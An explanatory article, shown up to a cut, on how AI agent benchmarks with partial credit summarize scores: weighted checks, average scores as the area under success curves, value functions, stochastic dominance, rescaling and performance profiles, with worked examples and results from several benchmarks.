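# Success Curves and Average Scores in AI Benchmarks with Partial Credit

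## What is partial credit, and how can a benchmark sum it up?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to an AI system to measure what it can do. On many benchmarks, a task has only two outcomes, pass and fail. Partial credit is a score between the two for incomplete or imperfect work. For example, an agent that does two thirds of a job might earn 0.67 instead of 0. To summarize the scores from all the tasks, a benchmark's designers can average them, count the tasks that reach a chosen threshold, or draw a curve that shows this count at every possible threshold.

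Here, an AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the common terms. A task is one test, with a defined starting point and defined criteria for success. Each try at a task is an attempt, or "trial". The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators often run several. A grader scores an attempt and can be a program, another language model or a person. Graders of agents usually check the result of the agent's work, not the agent's description of it. If the task was to book a flight, the grader looks for a reservation in the airline's database, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. Terms vary a little between fields and institutions. For instance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,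 Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a task a "test item".

Pass-or-fail scoring worked well enough while tasks were short. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, the median task took a person about two minutes in the first version and takes about 1.6 hours in the second. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) kept the share of completed tasks as its main number but added a partial score built from an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The paper's reason was that pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that did most of the work and then missed a final verification step. Anthropic makes the same point with a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is better than an agent that fails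 at once.

Partial credit is also useful in training. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out in a text terminal, notes that intermediate rewards give a learning system feedback before a long run ends and help developers find the stage at which an agent went wrong.

Benchmarks have only partly moved away from pass-or-fail scoring. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) took tasks from 18 current benchmarks to study how well agents manage their time, and listed how each benchmark scores. Six give only a pass or a fail. Five give a partial score and also define a full pass. The remaining seven give a graded score with no pass mark.

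### Where a partial score comes from

Most partial scores start as a list of checks. The grader runs $K$ checks on the finished work and gives each one a result $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The designer has already given each check a weight $w_k$. The task score is the weighted share of the checks that the agent passed:

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and reports both average scores and pass rates. Its weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets a higher weight where a task needs it. Many of its checks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes all its tests, while others can give fractional scores. For example, if the task is to reproduce a published measurement, the check scores 1 when the agent's figure is within a set tolerance, and the score falls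 linearly to 0 as the error grows beyond that.

A second kind of score starts from a measured quantity, which the designer scales against a reference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, give agents 32 working scientific programs to speed up. If the original program takes time $B$ and the agent's version takes time $T$, the score is

$$R = C \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

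where $C$ is 1 if the new program still gives correct output and 0 if it does not. The score is the fraction of the original running time that the agent saved. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, one that runs four times as fast earns 0.75, and a correct program that is no faster earns nothing. No program finishes in zero time, so nobody can earn a full 1 on this scale, and a count of perfect scores would be useless. Liu and colleagues count speedups instead: their targets of 1.25 times and 2 times correspond to scores of 0.2 and 0.5.

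The reference can also be a fixed target, such as a win rate. For a board-game task in the set that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used, the grader takes the lowest of the agent's win rates against three computer opponents, divides it by 0.7 and caps the result at 1. An agent that wins 35% of its games against the hardest opponent therefore gets 0.5. Some quantities have no natural ceiling. YC-Bench, another of the 18, has agents run a simulated company and reports how many dollars are left at the end.

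The third source is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to grade the work. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research everyday questions and write reports, a model marks each criterion as a pass or a fail, and human annotators supply the weights. The arithmetic is then the same as for automatic checks. Other rubrics score each criterion on a scale. In PPTArena, a benchmark for editing slides, a model gives 0 to 5 points for following the instructions and 0 to 5 for visual quality. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add the two and divide by ten, so marks of 4 and 3 give a task score of 0.7.

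Rubrics can cover things no program can test, such as whether an email suits the occasion, but the marker becomes a source of error. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had two models mark the same attempts at simulated banking work. On the tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated employee, they agreed on 96.4% of the criteria that called for a model's judgement. Even so, the two markers put different models first. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average under one marker (0.538 against 0.510 for Gemini 4 Argon), while Gemini led under the other (0.571 to 0.566).

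Designers can also let one failure override the rest of the score. In Rupawalla's benchmark, an agent that fails a mandatory requirement, for example by paying out money while approval is still pending, gets zero for the whole task. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rest of the score by a safety factor, which drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action. A benchmark can also use a detailed rubric without giving partial credit. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent passes a rubric-graded task only if it meets every criterion.

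### A task with ten checks

Suppose an agent receives a folder of 50 supplier invoices. It has to match each one to a purchase order, write a payment file for the bank and email a summary to the manager. The task's designer grades the work with ten checks and decides that the total to be paid matters three times as much as anything else.

| Check | Weight $w$ | Result $r$ | $w \times r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
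| Payment file exists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| File follows the bank's format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every supplier appears in the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of invoices with the right purchase order (40 of 50) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No duplicate payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct currency conversion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct due dates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original invoices unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary in the manager's inbox | 1 | 0 | 0 |
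| Total correct to the cent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | | 7.8 |

The task score is 7.8 / 12 = 0.65. With equal weights, the same work would have scored 7.8 / 10 = 0.78. If the designer had made the correct total mandatory, the score would be 0. Under all-or-nothing grading, the attempt fails.

The heavy check also changes what an improvement is worth. An agent that gets the total right but repeats every other result scores 10.8 / 12 = 0.90. An agent that sends the email and still gets the total wrong scores 8.8 / 12, about 0.73. Somebody chose the 3, and a different person might have chosen 2 or 10. (Whether 0.65 here means as much as 0.65 on some other task is a separate difficulty.)

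### From five scores to one number

Now let the same agent attempt four more tasks, once each, and suppose its five task scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.00. The average score is the sum of the task scores divided by the number of tasks $N$:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = \frac{1.00 + 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.40 + 0.00}{5} = 0.60$$

Papers often call this the mean reward, since "reward" is the usual word for a task score in machine learning.

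The alternative is to choose a threshold, written $\tau$ (the Greek letter tau), which is the lowest score that counts as a success. The pass rate at $\tau$ is the fraction of tasks whose score is at least that high:

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts successes. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent succeeds on three of the five tasks, so $S(0.5)$ is 60%. At 0.9, it succeeds on two, so $S(0.9)$ is 40%. The full-pass rate is $S(1)$, the strictest case, where only full marks count as success. The agent gets full marks on one task, so its full-pass rate is 20%. At this threshold, the near miss of 0.95 counts the same as the score of 0.

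The success curve is the same function $S(\tau)$ with the threshold left free to move. For a finite set of tasks it is a staircase that goes down from left to right, with a step at each score the agent obtained:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Tasks that succeed | $S(\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| above 0, up to 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| above 0.40, up to 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| above 0.65, up to 0.95 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
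| above 0.95, up to 1 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Every pass rate is one point on this curve. A reader can also recover all five scores from the positions of the steps, but not which task each score came from.

When there are several attempts per task, evaluators usually average within each task first and then across tasks, so that every task has equal weight. Repeated attempts also let evaluators estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

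The two measures can favour different models. Rupawalla gave each model eight attempts at 25 banking tasks that needed no conversation. Gemini 4 Argon fully passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 17 at least once and six all eight times. Both measures also need a definition of success, so using them with partial credit again requires a threshold. Rupawalla required full marks, while Ye and colleagues count an attempt as a success if its score exceeds 0.75.

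The agent with the five scores above has an average of 0.60 and a full-pass rate of 20%. Both figures are correct, but they can rank agents differently. Suppose a second agent scores 0.70 on all five tasks. It has a higher average (0.70 against 0.60) and a higher pass rate at 0.5 (100% against 60%), but a lower full-pass rate (0% against 20%) because it never finishes a task.

Real benchmarks show the same conflict in milder form. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on command-line office work. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest average score, 0.82, but came fourth on full passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of full passes, 45.3%, but came fifth on average score. Agents with the same average can also differ in how often they reach a given target. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both averaged 37.9%. Terra made 24 of the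 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast, while DeepSeek made 20. But DeepSeek made 11 programs at least twice as fast, while Terra made 8. Each agent had only one run per program, so a lead of three programs could easily be luck.

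## How is the average related to the success curve?

The average score equals the area under the success curve for any set of scores between 0 and 1. Curves of very different shapes can enclose the same area, so readers can calculate the average from the curve but cannot recover the curve from the average.

To see why the two are equal, take a single task on which a model scores 0.65. The attempt succeeds at every threshold from 0 up to 0.65 and fails at every threshold above that. Its success curve is a rectangle 1 high and 0.65 wide, so the area is 0.65, which is the score. In symbols, for task $i$:

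$$R_i = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge \tau]\, d\tau$$

With $N$ tasks, the success curve is the average of $N$ such rectangles, and the area under an average of curves is the average of their areas:

$$\int_0^1 S(\tau)\, d\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge \tau]\, d\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = \bar{R}$$

Each task can be drawn as a horizontal bar, $R_i$ long and $1/N$ high. If the bars are stacked with the longest at the bottom, the right-hand edge of the stack is the success curve. Adding up the areas of the bars gives the average score, and adding up thin vertical slices of the same stack gives the integral of the curve, so the two are equal.

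The agent with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.00 makes a quick check. Multiplying the width of each stair by its height gives

$$0.40 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.30 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.60,$$

which is the average from before.

The identity is classical. Statisticians use it to get the mean lifetime from a survival curve, which shows the share of a group still alive at each age, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states it in that setting. *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments* (Vila, Nakano and Castro, 2026) proves it without assuming that the scores vary smoothly. This is useful here because agents' scores tend to pile up at a few values, such as 0 and 1.

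Benchmark designers have not always noticed that the area under the success curve equals the average score. In visual tracking, a program follows an object through a video, and its score on each frame is the overlap between the region it marks and the true one, from 0 to 1. Two papers from 2013 plotted the share of frames above each overlap threshold and used the area under the plot to compare trackers, without explaining what the area measured. Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan (2015), in *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited*, proved that this area is the average overlap, which can be calculated without plotting the curve.

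Papers differ on whether a score equal to the threshold counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) counts only scores strictly above the threshold, while the definition used here also counts scores equal to it. The area under the curve is the same either way, because the two curves differ only at isolated points, which have no width. But when the maximum score is 1, no score can exceed it, so a strict curve always ends at zero and its last point does not give the full-pass rate.

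The average score is the area under the success curve, so it equals the pass rate averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with every threshold weighted equally. Raising a task's score from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore increases the average as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1.0, although only the second increase completes the task.

On a benchmark where each task has $K$ equally weighted yes-or-no checks, the average works out as

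$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\left[S\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K}\right) + S\!\left(\tfrac{2}{K}\right) + \dots + S(1)\right]$$

The full-pass rate is one of the $K$ terms in the average. With four checks, it has a quarter of the weight. With 27, which is close to the average number in OSWorld 2.0, it would have less than 4%. Splitting the same task into more checks therefore gives a finer score, but makes the average depend less on whether the agent finished.

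### Three models with the same average

Suppose three models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A scores 0.5 on every task. Model B scores 1 on five tasks and 0 on the other five. Model C scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, and 0.5 on the one remaining task. All three average 0.5, but their success curves look nothing like each other:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
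| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A's curve stays at 1 until 0.5, then drops to 0. B's stays at 0.5 across the full width. C's descends in steps from the top left to the bottom right. The area under each curve is 0.5.

Someone who chose a threshold of 0.5 would put A first and B last. At 0.75 the order is the other way round. A is an extreme case, since moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 takes its pass rate from 100% to 0%, while B's pass rate is the same wherever the threshold stands. (This is also true of any benchmark with pass-or-fail scoring. If every score is 0 or 1, the average and the full-pass rate are the same number, and there is nothing to argue about.)

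### When some parts of the scale are worth more

The average gives every threshold equal weight, but an agent's user may want to weight them differently. Let the value function $u(R)$ be what a task score of $R$ is worth to that user. Economists call this a utility function. The only assumption is that $u$ never falls as the score rises.

The value of one attempt builds up as the score climbs from 0 to $R$. If $u'(\tau)$ is the slope of $u$ at $\tau$, that is, how much a little extra score is worth at that point, then

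$$u(R) = u(0) + \int_0^R u'(\tau)\, d\tau$$

An attempt collects the slope at $\tau$ only if its score gets as far as $\tau$. Averaging over all tasks replaces "gets as far as $\tau$" with the share of tasks that do, which is $S(\tau)$:

$$\text{mean value} = u(0) + \int_0^1 u'(\tau)\, S(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The weight on each threshold is thus the slope of the value function there. This formula is also well known. *Weighted Tail Random Variable* (2025) credits a general version to a 2020 paper by Liu, and *WUSH* (2025), a paper about compressing language models, proves it with integration by parts. The proof in *WUSH* assumes a smooth distribution of scores, which the argument above does not need.

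If the slope of $u$ is constant, every threshold has the same weight, and the mean value ranks models in the same order as the average score. When $u(R) = R$, the mean value equals the average score.

The full-pass rate is the opposite extreme. The value $u$ is 0 for any score below 1 and jumps to 1 at full marks. A jump has no ordinary slope, but the same reasoning applies. If $u$ jumps by $J$ at some threshold, every task that reaches the threshold contributes $J$, so the jump adds $J$ times the pass rate there. A single jump of 1 therefore gives the pass rate at its threshold, such as $S(1)$ at full marks or $S(0.75)$ at 0.75.

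In between lie value functions that bend. With $u(R) = R^2$ the slope is $2\tau$, so thresholds near full marks weigh the most. With $u(R) = \sqrt{R}$ the first bits of progress weigh the most. The three models then come out as follows:

| Model | $u = R$ | $u = R^2$ | $u = \sqrt{R}$ | Full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0 |

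A user may also value both partial progress and full completion. Suppose a task is worth 0.4 times its score, plus a bonus of 0.6 if it is completed. The mean value is then 0.4 times the average score plus 0.6 times the full-pass rate. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, reports both the average score and the share of tasks with a perfect score, so readers can calculate this mean for any split. To calculate the mean of $R^2$, they would also need the rest of the curve.

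At least one large examination uses a nonlinear value function in its marking rules. In Vietnam's school-leaving exam, which 1.13 million candidates sat in 2025, some questions consist of four statements to judge true or false. Getting one, two, three or four right earns 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested eight language models on these exams and compared the official marks with proportional credit, which would give 0.25 points for each correct statement.

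If the task score is the share of the four statements that a candidate judges correctly, the official rule has four jumps:

$$\text{mean mark} = 0.10\,S(0.25) + 0.15\,S(0.5) + 0.25\,S(0.75) + 0.50\,S(1)$$

The exam puts half of the weight on the pass rate for a complete answer, whereas proportional credit would put 0.25 on each of the four pass rates. A candidate who always gets two statements right, like model A, earns 0.25 per question. One who gets all four right half the time and none the other half, like model B, earns 0.50. Someone who flips a coin for each statement also gets half of them right on average and can expect about 0.31, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate.

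Real exam results can also have the same average but earn different points. On the 2026 Biology exam, the model Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed pattern of answers applied without looking at the questions each judged 11 of 16 statements correctly, an average of about 0.69. Qwen got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions and earned 1.75 points. The blind pattern got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35, because its correct answers happened to be concentrated in two questions. This is a reason to be a little wary of rules that give most of their points for complete answers when there are only a few questions and guessing carries little penalty.

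Over all the exams, Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but earned slightly less per question (0.881 points against 0.884). A change in the marking rule can therefore reverse the ranking of two models without any change in their answers, although a gap of 0.003 points is far too small to show that Qwen is the better model. With the same accuracy, Sonnet could have earned anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question under the official marking rule, depending on how its errors were spread over the questions.

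### When every value function agrees

Sometimes the choice of value function doesn't affect which model ranks higher. One success curve dominates another if it is never lower and is higher at one or more points. If model X's curve dominates model Y's, then X's mean value is at least as high as Y's under every value function that never decreases.

The proof takes one line, because $u(0)$ cancels when one mean value is subtracted from the other:

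$$\text{mean value of X} - \text{mean value of Y} = \int_0^1 u'(\tau)\,\big[S_X(\tau) - S_Y(\tau)\big]\, d\tau$$

The slope $u'$ is never negative, and by dominance neither is the bracket, so the integral is at least zero. The same argument covers jumps in $u$. If $u$ rises everywhere, X scores strictly higher. If $u$ is flat in places, the two can tie. For example, two models that never finish a task tie when only full passes count.

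The converse also holds. If every value function that never decreases gives X a mean at least as high as Y's, then X's pass rate is at least as high as Y's at every threshold, because each pass rate is the mean of one such function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold. So X dominates Y exactly when everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones would rank X at least as high as Y.

When two models have the same number of scores, we can check whether one dominates the other by sorting each model's scores from best to worst and comparing them position by position. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 dominate scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. They do not dominate 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, because 0.2 is less than 0.3.

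Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles. Agarwal and colleagues write that dominance is rare when a reinforcement learning benchmark has many tasks, and that the curves often cross at several points.

If two models' success curves cross, which model ranks higher depends on the value function. The curves of A and B cross at 0.5, and in the table above A wins by 0.71 to 0.50 under $\sqrt{R}$, while B wins by 0.50 to 0.25 under $R^2$. Whenever two curves cross, either model can be made to rank higher by choosing a value function that rises steeply at a threshold where that model is ahead and hardly at all elsewhere. Rankings of real models also change with the measure used. In *EverydayBench* (2026), one combination of model and agent software ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate.

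Curves that cross can still sometimes be ranked. Suppose a user is sure only that returns diminish, meaning that each extra bit of score is worth no more than the one before. The user can then compare the area under each curve from 0 to $t$, for every $t$. At $t = 0.5$, the area is 0.50 for A, 0.40 for C and 0.25 for B, and at every $t$, A's area is at least as large as C's, and C's is at least as large as B's. Every user with diminishing returns therefore ranks A at least as high as C and C at least as high as B. Because the three averages are equal, users with increasing returns rank them in the reverse order.

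This weaker condition is second-order stochastic dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) used both kinds of dominance, along with relaxed versions that tolerate some violation, to rank 12 language models. The relaxed versions can rank models even when their curves cross, but some users with sensible preferences would disagree with the ranking.

### Changing the scale

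A benchmark's designer often has several reasonable scales to choose from. The designers of Accelerate Bench, for example, chose the fraction of running time saved but could have used the speedup itself. For correct programs that are no slower than the original, one is an increasing function of the other:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

Suppose agent D makes each of two programs twice as fast, while agent E makes one of them four times as fast and leaves the other unchanged.

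| Agent | Time saved, program 1 | Time saved, program 2 | Average time saved | Speedups | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 |
| E | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 |

D leads on average time saved and E leads on average speedup, although the programs are the same in both cases. (Speedups have no upper limit, so the area that equals their average has to extend beyond 1.)

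Pass rates do not have this problem as long as the threshold is converted to the new scale. Saving at least half the time is the same as a speedup of at least 2, so D succeeds on both programs and E on one under either measure. In general, if $f$ is an increasing function, a score $R$ reaches $\tau$ exactly when $f(R)$ reaches $f(\tau)$. Rescaling therefore moves the points on both models' success curves horizontally in the same way, without changing their heights. A curve that was nowhere below another remains nowhere below it, so any increasing change of scale preserves dominance, although it may change the order of the averages.

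Rescaling the scores is mathematically the same operation as applying a value function. But a value function is supposed to express what somebody wants, while a scale may have been chosen only by convention.

Economists have long argued about this in the context of happiness surveys, in which people choose between a few answers such as "not too happy" and "very happy". The answers have an order but no natural distances between them. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) states that one group's mean is higher than another's on every increasing rescaling if and only if the first group's distribution first-order dominates the second's. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argued that the estimated distributions of happiness behind the answers almost always cross in large samples, so some rescaling will reverse the ranking. For example, whether men have become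 happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution.

Many benchmark scores have a clearer meaning than an answer in a happiness survey. A score of 0.5 can mean that the agent cut the running time in half or passed five checks out of ten. But whether passing half the checks is worth half as much as passing all of them is still an open question, just as the distance between two levels of happiness is.

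It also matters how extreme a rescaling must be to reverse the order. If one model is ahead at every threshold up to 0.95 and slightly behind above that, only a function that puts nearly all the value at the top of the scale will reverse the averages. Such a function would seem far-fetched in a happiness survey, but it is close to how the full-pass rate scores an agent benchmark.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a later paper in the happiness debate, recommends that analysts routinely report whether their results hold under increasing transformations of the scale. For two models on a benchmark, plotting both success curves on the same axes provides most of this information.

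All of this assumes that the same function applies to every task. If a designer rescales only one task, even dominance can disappear. For example, one model might score 0.6 and 0.3 on two tasks while another scores 0.2 and 0.5. The first model dominates because its higher score beats the second model's higher score (0.6 to 0.5) and its lower score beats the second model's lower score (0.3 to 0.2). If the designer halves the scores on the first task only, the first model has 0.3 and 0.3, the second has 0.1 and 0.5, and the curves cross.

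### What the curve leaves out

Two models can have the same success curve and pass entirely different tasks. For example, a model C could get full marks on the five tasks where model B gets nothing, and nothing on the five where B gets full marks. Both models would pass 50% of the tasks at every threshold above zero. A user who sent each task to the model that passes it would complete all ten, but a user with two identical copies of B would complete only five.

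Dominance can even hold for a model that loses on most tasks. Suppose model F and model G attempt ten tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| G | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

G scores higher than F on nine of the ten tasks. But when each set of scores is sorted from highest to lowest, F ties G in the top position and leads by 0.05 in every other, so F dominates G. If all ten tasks matter equally, F does at least as well as G under every value function. G is still the better choice for a user whose work resembles tasks 2 to 10.

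For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also measuring the probability of improvement, which is the chance that one system beats another on a randomly chosen task. Here it is 90% in G's favour. This measure counts a win by 0.05 the same as a win by 0.90, so it is useful alongside the curve but would be a poor replacement for it.

The curve also does not show which tasks were hard. Čehovin and colleagues raise this problem about a related plot that sorts each tracker's results from best to worst. The videos end up in a different order for each tracker, so comparing two trackers at the same position may mean comparing an easy video with a hard one. A benchmark has to measure difficulty separately. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, defines a question's difficulty as the mean score of the 17 models that attempted it, so a different set of models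 could give a different order. LALA's researchers also pair two models' scores on each question when they estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the models, which two success curves alone don't allow.

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) re-tested six methods of controlling traffic lights. An earlier benchmark had reported good results for one of them, a learning method called IPPO. On a single junction, its delays were 0.84 times those of a fixed timer. The researchers then ran all six methods on 164 types of junction from Salt Lake City and weighted each type by how common it was. IPPO's delays rose to 1.7 times the timer's, the worst result of the six.

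## What kinds of success curve are in use?

Success curves are older than AI agents, and researchers in several fields have drawn them under other names. The curves differ mainly in what the horizontal axis measures. It can measure how close a program came to the speed of the fastest program, how a score compares with a fixed reference, how many times faster a piece of code became, or how well two rectangles overlap.

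### Performance profiles

In numerical optimization, a solver is a program that searches for the values that minimize or maximize some quantity. Researchers compare solvers by timing them on the same set of test problems. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, explained why the average time is a poor summary. A few very hard problems can dominate the average, and a solver that fails on a problem has no finishing time to include. Researchers then either drop that problem for every solver, which is unfair to those that solved it, or invent a penalty. Counting how often each solver is fastest avoids these problems but doesn't show how much faster it was.

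Dolan and Moré divided each solver's time by the fastest time on the same problem. If solver $s$ takes time $t_{p,s}$ on problem $p$, its performance ratio is

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\text{fastest time of any solver on } p}$$

The performance profile is the share of the $n$ problems that the solver finishes within a factor $f$ of the fastest:

$$\rho_s(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} \mathbf{1}[r_{p,s} \le f]$$

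At $f = 1$, the profile gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. As $f$ grows, the profile rises and levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve, because a failure counts as a ratio larger than any $f$ on the plot.

In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. LOQO and another solver, MINOS, each solved about 70% within four times the fastest time. A third, SNOPT, was fastest on fewer problems but eventually solved over 90%. A user who cares most about speed would therefore choose LOQO, and one who cares most about getting an answer would choose SNOPT. Some ratios to the fastest time were above 1,000, so Dolan and Moré also drew the plot on a logarithmic axis, where each unit to the right doubles the ratio.

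A performance profile becomes an ordinary success curve if a solver scores $R = 1/r$ on each problem it solves and 0 on each it fails. The fastest solver then scores 1, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.5. Finishing within a factor $f$ of the fastest time is the same as scoring at least $1/f$, so $\rho(f) = S(1/f)$, and the rules about dominance and crossing also apply to performance profiles.

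Others had drawn similar graphs earlier, but *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits Dolan and Moré with making them mainstream. Their paper had more than 1,750 citations by May 2016, according to *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016). *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still lists performance profiles among the most widely used tools in continuous optimization.

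### When a competitor joins or leaves

The reference in a performance profile is the fastest solver on each problem, so it depends on which solvers are compared. Gould and Scott compared three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them, and mi35 was fastest on fewer problems than diag. The curve for mi35 was the lowest of the three at every factor up to 5. But when Gould and Scott removed ma97 and redrew the plot with the same times, mi35 was ahead of diag at every factor up to 10.

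They reproduced the effect with five made-up problems. The table shows the times of three solvers, followed by the performance ratios of B and C with and without A in the comparison:

| Problem | Time A | Time B | Time C | B, with A | C, with A | B, without A | C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
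| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

With A included, C finishes 60% of the problems within twice the fastest time and B finishes 40%. Without A, C still finishes 60%, but B finishes 100%.

Removing A divides the ratios on problems 2 to 5 by 1.2, 2, 5 and 2.5. Because these divisors differ, the order of the two curves can reverse, which could not happen if every ratio were divided by the same number. On problem 4, for example, B was five times slower than A and C was twenty times slower, so both had high ratios. Without A, B is the fastest and C is four times slower than B.

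Gould and Scott conclude that a profile of several solvers shows which one is most often close to the best, but doesn't reliably rank the rest. They suggest finding the runner-up by removing the leader and redrawing the plot, and repeating this until two solvers remain.

Machine learning benchmarks that use performance profiles have the same problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, which measures how quickly training algorithms bring a neural network to a set level of quality on eight tasks. A submission's score is the area under its performance profile between factors of 1 and 4, divided by 3. Because areas under such curves are averages, this is the same as giving a submission with ratio $r$ on a task partial credit of $(4 - r)/3$, or none if $r$ is 4 or more, and averaging over the tasks.

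If a new submission halves the best time on one task, the previous winner's credit for that task falls from 1 to 2/3. A submission that took twice as long as the previous winner now takes four times as long as the best, so its credit falls from 2/3 to 0. Dahl and colleagues warn that profiles change whenever submissions enter or leave, and that comparing winning scores from different years does not show how much faster training has become. They recommend also publishing the raw training times, so that others can recalculate the profiles or track progress using the geometric mean of the times.

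A method's score can change a lot depending on which methods it is compared with. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) compares methods that language models can use to search for solutions to number puzzles and Sudoku. One of its measures is the area under each method's performance profile. Monte Carlo tree search with GPT-4o scored 7.16 for efficiency when compared with two other settings of the same method, and 3.68 when compared with three different methods. Both the ratios and the right-hand limit of the area depend on the methods compared, so neither score means much by itself.

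### Counting runs or averaging them first

When scores are measured against a fixed reference, adding a competitor doesn't change the other competitors' curves. Agarwal and colleagues proposed score distributions of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. For Atari video games, researchers usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The horizontal axis shows this rescaled score and continues beyond 1, since agents can outscore the human.

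Training the same algorithm twice can give quite different results, so researchers do several runs per game. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs of each and a score $x_{m,n}$ for run $n$ of task $m$, the score distribution is the share of all runs above the threshold:

$$S_{\text{run}}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } x_{m,n} > \tau}{M \times N}$$

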